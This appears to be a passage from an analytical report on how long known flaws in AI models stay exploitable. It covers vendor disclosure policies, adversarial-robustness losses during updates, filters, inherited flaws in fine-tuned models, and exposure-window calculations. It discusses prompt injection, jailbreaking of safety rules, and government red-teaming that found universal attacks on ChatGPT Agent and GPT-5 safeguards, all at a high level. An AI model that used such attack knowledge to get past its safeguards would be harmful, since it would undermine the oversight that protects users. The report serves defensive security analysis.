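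Ordinary computing has a few permanent flaws too. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) compare unpatchable flaws in AI with Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic across the internet. That protocol is insecure by design, but the internet relies on it too heavily for it to be replaced. The argument from dependence predicts something similar for models, though Sinha and colleagues think that AI systems are not yet locked in to the same degree.

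They recommend treating an unpatchable flaw as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within it. An owner can then truthfully report a fix for one attack while the underlying flaw remains, as OpenAI did with Atlas.

Lohn and Hoffman's doubts about real-world attacks have partial support. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports on the August 2026 list of the ten main risks in language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, although it wouldn't have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers found prompt injection unreliable. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent at least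 shows that skilled testers can make prompt injection work about half the time against a real product.

Some flaws remain to some degree in every version of a model, so customers are exposed to them however quickly they migrate. Dependence on older versions can't explain why these flaws persist, but it can still explain why some customers face more risk than they need to. If an old model resists 90% of attacks and its successor resists 97.13%, a customer who stays on the old one will suffer about three and a half times as many successful attacks.

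### Which flaws vendors accept reports about

Many software companies publish a policy on which vulnerabilities outside researchers may report, and some pay for valid reports. These policies show which flaws the companies expect to be able to fix. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public way to report a vulnerability at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies.

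Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies that did mention AI accepted or excluded each kind of flaw. These are some of their results:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
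| Getting a model to ignore its safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accept reports of flaws that break a traditional security rule, such as one customer seeing another's data. Engineers can often fix these in the software around the model. Vendors more often exclude flaws in the model's general behaviour. In their policies, Google warns that completely preventing users from getting around safety rules may be infeasible, and OpenAI describes problems with its models as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

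But only two vendors said they excluded flaws because they couldn't be patched. Eight said that the flaws had no demonstrated impact, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Vendors may still act on problems they exclude. OpenAI and seven others accept reports about AI through a separate channel without paying for them, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors were revising them often.

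### Hardened models that lose resistance

A model that is more secure on average can be less secure in particular cases. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues showed this in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), using seven published classifiers that sort small colour images into ten categories. The classifiers' developers had hardened them against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake.

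The researchers tested each model on 2,000 pictures. For each picture, a program searched for an alteration, within a small fixed limit, that would make the model give a wrong label. The error under attack, which is the share of pictures a model got wrong after this search, ranged from 36.70% for the most robust of these hardened models to 44.15% for the least robust.

Angioni and colleagues then treated each pair of models as a possible update and counted robustness negative flips, which are pictures where the old model withstands the search and the new one doesn't. The rate is

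RNF = (1/m) Σⱼ 1(old(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ and new(x″ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ)

where m is the number of pictures and yⱼ is the right label for picture j. The search program attacks each model separately, so x′ⱼ is the altered picture it found for the old model and x″ⱼ the one it found for the new model.

When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, about 2% to 6% of the pictures lost their resistance to attack. In one update, error under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. Of the 2,000 pictures, 144 became resistant and 126 lost their resistance, a net gain of 18. An attacker can concentrate on those 126, much as the bank's fraudster could look for payments that only the new model lets through.

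#### Compatibility at the expense of security

The researchers also tried to make the new models more compatible with the old ones. For ten updates, they trained the new model further with positive-congruent training, the method described earlier that penalises a new model for departing from the old one, especially where the old one was right. They compared this with two versions of the method that train on attacked pictures. These are the results for the update with 126 lost pictures:

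| Model | Ordinary error | Negative flips | Error under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14.66% | – | 41.55% | – |
| New model, unchanged | 12.89% | 3.34% | 40.65% | 6.30% |
| New model after positive-congruent training | 6.77% | 1.20% | 66.10% | 26.10% |
| The same method on attacked pictures | 9.80% | 2.10% | 47.55% | 10.95% |
| Angioni and colleagues' own method | 11.25% | 2.30% | 40.45% | 6.00% |

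In one update, positive-congruent training nearly halved the new model's ordinary error and removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips. But error under attack rose from 40.65% to 66.10%, and more than a quarter of all the pictures lost the resistance they had under the old model. An owner who checked only accuracy and compatibility would have missed these losses. In another of the ten updates, error under attack reached 84.05%.

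Positive-congruent training uses unaltered pictures, so nothing in it works to preserve the model's hardening. The model's ordinary error fell as it lost its defences, which fits Lohn and Hoffman's point that hardening reduces accuracy. Angioni and colleagues didn't repeat the further training without the compatibility term, so imitating the old model may not have caused this loss. Ordinary further training on unaltered pictures might have had a similar effect.

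#### A remedy with a small gain

Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, trains on attacked pictures and uses two existing models as guides. In a simplified notation, the loss for one picture is

L = γ · ℓ(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), s(x′)) + β · 1(old(x′) = y) · D(f(x′), old(x′))

Here f is the model in training, s is the unchanged new model, and x′ is a picture the program has altered to make this loss as large as it can. The first term, ℓ, is the ordinary loss, which is small when f gives the right label y. D measures how far apart two models' raw scores are. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1.

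The second term keeps the model being trained close to the more robust new model on every attacked picture. The third term pulls it towards the old model only on attacked pictures that the old model gets right. Positive-congruent training pulls it towards the old model everywhere, including where the old model was easy to fool.

Across the ten updates, the method lowered the rate of robustness negative flips by an average of 0.18 percentage points compared with installing the new model directly, or about four pictures in 2,000. The rate fell in seven updates and rose in three. Ordinary negative flips fell by one point, and error under attack rose by 0.29 points. The method makes the new model somewhat more compatible with the old one with little loss of security, but it hardly reduces the number of pictures that lose their resistance to attack.

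The experiment used one dataset of small images, and its ten updates had the highest rates of lost resistance among updates that improved both accuracy and robustness. Angioni and colleagues expect the same problem in filters for spam and malicious software, but they didn't test any. If the problem does occur there, consumers have a good reason to test even a security update before installing it, which lengthens the exposure window. The fix itself could also be worse if customers who depend on the old behaviour press the developer to preserve it and the developer checks only for ordinary negative flips.

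### Filters as a fast fix

A provider can often block an attack without changing the model's weights by using a filter, a program that checks the model's inputs or outputs. It can update the filter within days while every consumer stays on the same snapshot. If filters worked well enough, slow migration would matter much less.

The best evidence that patching a model can work comes from OpenAI's cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute. From May to August 2025, the institute's testers looked for ways around the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the two teams met about once a week.

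The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected its policy enforcement, and retrained some of the classifiers that monitor conversations. It also closed configuration gaps that had let harmful content pass unchecked. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off so many warnings while developing it that an ordinary user would probably have been banned.

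The testers had advantages that attackers lack, including details of the safeguards and protection from being banned. On the other hand, OpenAI was working closely with a government institute on one of the most serious risks it faces. OpenAI may respond more slowly to a flaw that costs a few customers money.

#### What filters miss

A filter leaves the flaw in the model, so an attack that gets past the filter still works. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A language model used as a filter can recognise more variations. However, *Beyond guardrails*, a post by engineers at the software company Red Hat, points out that a small filter model may fail to understand a disguised instruction that the larger model behind it can follow. A filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

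Several layers of protection work better than one. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes developers who combine safety training with filters and monitoring after release. It also reports that attackers who can try repeatedly get through about half of protections. If an attacker had a 50% chance of passing each of three independent layers, the chance of passing all three would be 12.5%, but it would be higher if the layers shared a weakness.

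#### Filters also change outputs

Updating a filter can break a downstream system in the same way as updating a model. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 200 are attacks. A new filter stops 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other requests. Each day it stops 190 attacks but also blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests, more than five for every attack it stops.

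Those 1,000 requests may come mostly from a few customers. A bank that handles many distressing complaint letters could suddenly get many more refusals, as in the earlier example, even though it has pinned its snapshot. The provider usually gives no notice of a filter change, since notice would also help attackers. Retraining a filter that is a trained classifier can also cause negative flips, so the filter may let through an attack it used to stop.

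Filters therefore avoid the delay of migration by accepting the risks of silent replacement, which makes most sense for dangerous flaws.

#### Copies that a provider's filter can't reach

A provider's filter protects only traffic that passes through the provider's computers. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave the filter out, and an attacker has good reason to. Sinha and colleagues note that developers can't mitigate vulnerabilities in a model after releasing it openly. An honest user of such a model can add a filter, but has to learn about the flaw first.

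Models on phones and other devices fall in between. The manufacturer can send out a new filter as a software update. The filter is smaller and easier to test than a new model, but some devices will still get it late.

#### Limiting what the model can do

The owner of an application can also reduce the harm a misled model could do. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what the system may do, whatever the model's output. When a model reads text from an outsider, for example, the program should give it no more power than that outsider has. The bank could let a language model that reads complaint letters draft replies, but not see other customers' accounts or send money. OWASP similarly advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's own defences.

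Such limits keep working when the model changes, and they also protect applications that run downloaded weights. But a model's provider can't add them for its customers, because only the application's owner knows what the application needs to do. This supports Lohn and Hoffman's prediction that responsibility would shift towards users. Each owner has to add the limits separately, so the mitigation may spread as slowly as a migration to a new model.

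### Flaws that fine-tuned models inherit

Fine-tuning can carry a flaw from one model into many others. A company that fine-tunes a model starts from the base model's weights and changes them by some amount, so

w_tuned = w_base + d

where d is what the company's own training added. If the bank fine-tunes a general model on complaint letters, training changes the weights to produce better replies to complaints. Nothing in the letters pushes the model to resist misleading instructions, so any weakness of that kind in w_base is likely to remain. With an adapter, the base weights don't change at all.

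Now suppose the base model's developer finds a fix and publishes weights w_base + c, where c is the correction. The bank's model is still w_base + d. To get the fix, the bank has to fine-tune the new base model on its letters and test the result. If 200 companies have fine-tuned the old base model, each of them has to do the same with its own data. Some companies may no longer be able to repeat the training with the same provider. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers, for example, will lose that option in January 2027.

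A fine-tuned model may not inherit its base model's flaws. Fine-tuning can weaken a flaw by chance, but it can also strip out safety training or add a new weakness, so a company can't tell whether its own model is vulnerable just by checking which base model it came from. Lohn and Hoffman therefore recommend that people who report a flaw include a working demonstration, so that each user can test their own copy. The demonstration would also help attackers, but in 2022 Lohn and Hoffman considered that risk small because attacks on models were unreliable. CAISI's success against ChatGPT Agent makes it harder to assume that attacks are still unreliable.

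Applications that call someone else's model inherit its flaws even if they don't fine-tune it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in four other countries, has a section on the risks that agents inherit from language models. The agencies advise organisations to begin with lower-risk tasks and build in security controls from the start, according to *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

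When a researcher finds such a flaw in an application, it may be unclear who should fix it. The application's maker may receive the report but be unable to change the model's weights, while the model's provider may never hear of the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass these reports on or disclose which models they use, so that researchers can contact the provider.

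## How long known flaws stay exploitable

Premise 5 is that an old version of a model stays reachable after a better one is ready. How much this matters depends on how long everything before it takes. The exposure window has four parts:

W = R + F + T + M

R is the time until someone who has found the flaw reports it to the model's owner. F is the time the owner takes to make a fix, T the time to test it, and M the time until the last consumer has moved to the fixed version. M includes the time consumers spend on their own tests. Companies rarely publish separate dates for making and testing a fix, so most measurements combine F and T.

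### Waiting for the last consumer

As with other migrations, a security fix is fully deployed only when the slowest consumer has moved to it. If 20 consumers each have a 90% chance of moving within 60 days of the fix, and they move independently, the chance that all 20 move in that time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

To estimate how long the last one takes, suppose the moving times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. A consumer that hasn't moved yet is then equally likely to move on any given day, however long it has already waited. When k consumers remain, the next one moves after 30/k days on average, so the expected time for all 20 is

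30 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 108 days.

The first consumer moves after a day and a half on average, while the last five take up almost two-thirds of the total. Larger numbers of consumers lengthen the wait, but slowly:

| Consumers | Average time until the last has moved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days |
| 10 | 88 days |
| 20 | 108 days |
| 200 | 176 days |
| 2,000 | 245 days |

If the owner needs 100 days to make and test a fix, waiting for consumers takes less time than that when there are ten of them and far more when there are 2,000.

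Both calculations assume that consumers move independently, but their delays often have a common cause. If all 20 are waiting for the same software library to support the new model, they may all move in the same week. In the extreme case where they always move together, the chance that all have moved within 60 days is 90% instead of 12%.

A shared deadline also limits M, which can't exceed 60 days if the provider retires the old version on day 60. But if consumers move at the same rate as before, an average of 20 × e⁻², or 2.7, will still be using the old version on that day, and their applications will fail. A firm date may reduce that number by making consumers move faster.

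### How long ordinary software takes

Ordinary software provides a baseline because researchers and vendors have recorded for years when flaws were reported and fixed. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analysed a decade of these records, including advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. In a sample of 1,417 advisories, the yearly median time to release a fix ranged from 96 to 119 days between 2016 and 2026. Developers of the Chrome web browser were faster, fixing flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

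The Zero Day Initiative's medians are all just below its 120-day limit, so vendors' pace may depend as much on the deadline as on the difficulty of the work. The medians also leave out flaws that nobody fixed. Outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that researchers reported in large batches. In programmes that selected their reports more carefully, the share was 58% to 94%, although Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differed in the severity and age of the flaws.

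A fix then has to reach users. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which silent updates reached half of the machines in 27 days and manual updates took 41. In companies, a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. If the same fraction of unpatched machines updated each day, as the exponential model assumes, a patch that reached half of them in 41 days would reach 90% in about 136. The company figure comes from a different study, but it suggests that the slowest users take longer than the model predicts and that the estimate of 108 days is too optimistic.

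These delays occur even though most security patches for ordinary software are meant to leave its normal outputs unchanged. Model updates could therefore be slow even if no consumer depended on the old version's outputs.

Attackers often exploit flaws faster than organisations fix them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their publication, the median time from publication to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed about a quarter or more of these flaws on or before the day of publication. According to a Verizon report cited by Lbath and colleagues, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

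### Software packages used by language models

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language-model projects and found 890 known vulnerabilities in the software packages the projects used. The packages' maintainers had fixed 68.9% of these before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, in a median of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

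When a project updated a package for security reasons, it did so a median of 11 days after the fixed version came out, though the slowest update took 502 days. These figures cover only updates that projects made, and only nine of the 52 projects had recorded any security fixes. Of the 33 projects with a file listing the package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw.

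Some of these projects may have been safe because they never used the faulty part of the package. Liu and colleagues also counted a range of permitted versions as vulnerable if it included any flawed version, although a new installation would usually pick the latest permitted version.

The longest delay came before disclosure. A median of 56.2 months passed between the release of the first flawed version and publication of the flaw. Most of this time falls outside the exposure window, since probably nobody knew about the flaw for much of it. Faster updates would therefore remove only a small part of the time during which an attacker could have discovered and used a typical flaw in these packages.

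### AI products with published dates

Public records of flaws in AI products that include both a report date and a fix date are less common. Here are four, one involving a malware detector and three involving Microsoft's Copilot assistants:

| Product and flaw | Vendor learned of it | Vendor fixed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CylancePROTECT | 18 July 2019 | From 21 July 2019 | 3 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, "EchoLeak" | January 2025 | By June 2025 | Nearly 5 months |
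| Copilot Personal, "Reprompt" | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| Copilot Personal, "CoSnitch" | December 2025 | By 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

#### Cylance's malware detector

CylancePROTECT used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. On 18 July 2019, researchers published a way to make malicious files look harmless to it. Cylance learned of the flaw that same day, so attackers could learn of it as soon as the company did. The researchers said the method worked on about 85% of the malicious files they tried, while Cylance put the figure at 50%, according to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

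Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), announced three days later that it had fixed the scoring on its own servers and would send new software to customers' machines "in the next few days". The company had added checks against tampering, strengthened the model, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. A vendor can therefore change a model's behaviour within days when it has to.

The patch may not have removed the flaw. CERT/CC expected it to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. Machines received the patch only once they connected to Cylance's service. According to SC Media, the company promised the automatic fix to customers "running current versions", so customers with older versions may have stayed exposed for longer. The three days in the table therefore cover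 only the time until a fix was available, not the full period of exposure.

#### Microsoft's Copilot assistants

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that could expose a user's data without the user doing anything. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack in each affected application. It had a fix ready by April, but this wasn't enough, and it found further problems in May. The Decoder reports that Microsoft released the April fix, whereas TechSpot describes it as delayed. After fixing the flaw, Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that "no customer action is required".

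Researchers at Varonis, another security company, later found two flaws, Reprompt and CoSnitch, in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The Next Web gives the dates for Reprompt. *Copilot Exposed Its Own Vulnerabilities When Prompted* (Alger, 2026) reports that Varonis notified Microsoft of CoSnitch in December 2025 and that patches came out on 18 August 2026. In an advisory published that day, Microsoft described the flaw as already fully mitigated and said users didn't need to do anything. Microsoft may have fixed it earlier, so CoSnitch stayed exploitable for at most about eight months after Varonis reported it.

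For EchoLeak and CoSnitch, M was close to zero because Microsoft could fix the flaws without waiting for its customers. Nearly all the delay came from making and testing the fixes. Dependence may still have added to that delay inside Microsoft, for example if engineers had to check that a change wouldn't break other Copilot features.

Three flaws in one vendor's products don't establish a typical fix time, especially since researchers may be more likely to publicise flaws that were serious or slow to fix. These cases do show that a known flaw in an AI product can stay exploitable for months even when the vendor controls every copy.

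#### Secret flaws and public ones

A flaw that only its finder and the vendor know about is much less dangerous than a published one. Aim Security kept EchoLeak secret until Microsoft had fixed it, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people independently find about 5.7% of secret software flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw that stays secret for eight months has about a 4% chance of being rediscovered.

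AI agents have probably raised that chance. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed publication date. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents, working from only a rough idea of the flaw, found an exploit before the public patch. But Lbath and colleagues have so far found no clear reduction in the time from publication to the first recorded attack.

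### Hosted models and copies on other machines

Once a provider retires an old snapshot from its hosted service, nobody can attack it there, and any consumer that hasn't moved gets errors. Among the late migrations that Kim's two researchers judged real, something broke in 63% of those away from Anthropic models and 19% of those away from OpenAI models. Developers who pay OpenAI to keep an old model running may stay exposed for longer.

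People can keep running a downloaded copy indefinitely. Scans of servers running Ollama, a program for running downloaded language models, provide some evidence of how long outdated software stays in use. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers that anyone could reach over the internet. About 1,000 of them, or 8%, ran versions with a serious flaw catalogued in 2024. In a separate scan, Malware Patrol sampled 4,400 such servers and found that only about 7% ran the latest stable release.

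These figures may overstate the problem, because people who leave a server open to the internet are probably less careful than most. The flaws were in Ollama itself, not in the models' weights, and an owner can normally update Ollama and keep the same model. Dependence on the model's outputs is therefore unlikely to explain why the old versions were still running.

A simpler explanation is that the owners didn't know they needed to update. Ollama released a fix for another critical flaw on 25 February 2026 but, according to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, didn't identify it as a security fix in the release notes. For two months, the flaw also had no CVE number, the standard label security scanners use to recognise known flaws. An owner who installed only urgent updates would have had no reason to install this one.

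Manufacturers can update copies on phones and other devices, but a device that never connects again stays exposed.

### The weakest version still reachable

If an attacker can choose between versions, the weakest one determines the risk. Take the earlier example of an old model that resists 90% of attacks and a new one that resists 97.13%. If 95% of requests go to the new model, the average attack succeeds

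0.95 × 2.87% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 3.2%

of the time, down from 10% before the update. But an attacker who sends every attack to the old model still succeeds 10% of the time, and will continue to do so until the last 5% of requests have moved.

Not every attacker can choose which version to attack. Someone who wants a particular company's data has to attack the version that company uses. But someone who wants a model's help with a forbidden task can open an account and call any version the provider offers, and a criminal who will accept any victim can look for the companies that are slowest to update. The fraudster at the invented bank can switch versions by making transfers instead of card payments.

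Running two versions can be less secure than running either one alone. In one of the updates of hardened image classifiers described earlier, attacks succeeded on 831 of 2,000 pictures (41.6%) with the old model and 813 (40.7%) with the new one. But those 813 included 126 pictures on which attacks against the old model had failed. An attacker who could send each picture to either model would therefore succeed on 831 + 126 = 957 pictures (47.9%). In this case, adding the more robust model would increase the risk until the owner switched the old one off.

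A provider can reduce this risk without breaking existing applications by closing the old version to new customers as soon as it learns of a serious flaw. Google Cloud already closes versions to new customers one month before an ordinary retirement. This restriction stops attackers from opening an account just to use the old version, but it doesn't protect existing customers whose applications pass text from outsiders to the model.

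### How much of the delay comes from dependence

No published study appears to isolate how customers' dependence on a model's existing outputs affects how long known flaws stay exploitable. To measure this, researchers would need to compare similar customers offered the same security fix, some in an update that preserved the old outputs and some in one that didn't, and record when each customer switched to the update.

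The closest evidence is mixed on how much the work of adapting delays an update. In Kim's data, applications that needed hundreds of new lines of code didn't migrate later than those that needed six, which suggests that this work wasn't the main obstacle. But Feedzai estimated that preserving its client's score distribution brought a launch forward by ten weeks. Neither case involved a security fix, and people may act faster when they know that attackers could exploit the old version.

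There is better evidence for some of the other causes:

EchoLeak went unfixed for months partly because Microsoft's first attempts to contain it failed. Developers still have no complete fix for prompt injection in general, so migrating to another model version cannot end the exposure.

AI medical devices cleared in the United States in 2025 waited a median of 142 days for clearance. If changing a model's weights required a new clearance that took as long, approval alone would take longer than the 96 to 119 days that vendors in the Zero Day Initiative typically need to make and release a fix.

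**Cost and weak incentives.** *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. It argues that many firms spend little on security because they don't expect attackers to bother with them. That expectation may have been reasonable when each attack took a lot of skilled work, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce that work so much that it will no longer be reasonable.

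Customers can't fix a flaw promptly if they don't know about it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the three companies paid researchers who had reported flaws in their AI agents, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. A customer who had pinned an older version might have seen no reason to update.

Vendors may also learn about flaws late because they haven't asked for reports. In 2016, academic researchers published the first attack that copied a model through its answers, but Piao and colleagues found that no vendor's policy explicitly invited reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did so in 2023. Companies may have accepted reports before then, so the seven-year gap doesn't measure how long reports were delayed. But until 2023, researchers couldn't have known from these policies whether a vendor wanted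 such reports.

These causes can also make dependence worse. A company that rarely checks for updates is unlikely to have test cases ready, so when it finally has to switch models, it will need longer to find out whether the new one works.

### Forcing an update or waiting

Once a provider has a corrected version of a model, it can retire the flawed one immediately or wait for customers to switch. OpenAI's policy allows either. Its minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and it sets no shorter minimum for those cases, so OpenAI could in principle retire a dangerous snapshot within a day.

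Suppose that k consumers still use the old version, and each takes another m days to move on average. Cutting one off costs it c. As long as any of them keeps the old version in service, attackers use it to do harm worth H a day, mostly to other people. If the provider waits another day, the harm is H, but about k/m consumers move in that time and avoid being cut off. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

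k · c / m > H.

With m = 30 days, c = $5,000 and H = $1,000 a day, waiting makes sense while more than six consumers remain. A provider that started with 20 would reach that point after about 36 days, compared with 108 days for everyone to move. If the harm were $10,000 a day, the provider should retire the old version at once.

If the flaw instead harms only the consumers who still use the old version, and each loses h a day, waiting costs k · h a day and still saves k · c / m, so k cancels out. With the same figures, waiting is worthwhile if each consumer loses less than about $167 a day, whether 20 remain or only one. So the provider has a special reason to cut off the last few only when their old version endangers other people.

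In the example, an outage harms only the consumer. But if a hospital uses the model to sort urgent messages, cutting off its access could be more dangerous than leaving the flaw in place. Redirecting the hospital's requests to the new version, as Google does for some retired models, would leave it relying on a model it hasn't tested.

Forcing an update is also less useful if the fix is incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% didn't fully remove the flaw. If Microsoft's customers had needed to adapt their software to the April fix for EchoLeak, they might have had to do the work twice.

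Retiring a snapshot suddenly can also help attackers. If a provider announces that it will withdraw a snapshot in three days for safety reasons, it tells everyone that the snapshot has a serious flaw. Schneier's example suggests that a vague hint can be enough for an AI agent to find the flaw, so the provider would do better to block the known attack with a filter before announcing the retirement.

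Providers may not lose much business by forcing customers to move. In Kim's study, only 8% of the migrations where the developer named the new model went to a different provider. Kim concludes that providers could give longer notice, since few affected customers leave anyway. But because so few leave, providers also have little financial reason to avoid unnecessary outages. Kim's data come from public projects, and a large business customer might be more willing to leave.

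An email telling customers about a model's emergency retirement may not reach the right person in time. Kim suggests that providers put a warning in the model's responses, where it would reach the running application. OpenAI already lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, so an application that checks it every day could alert its current owners.
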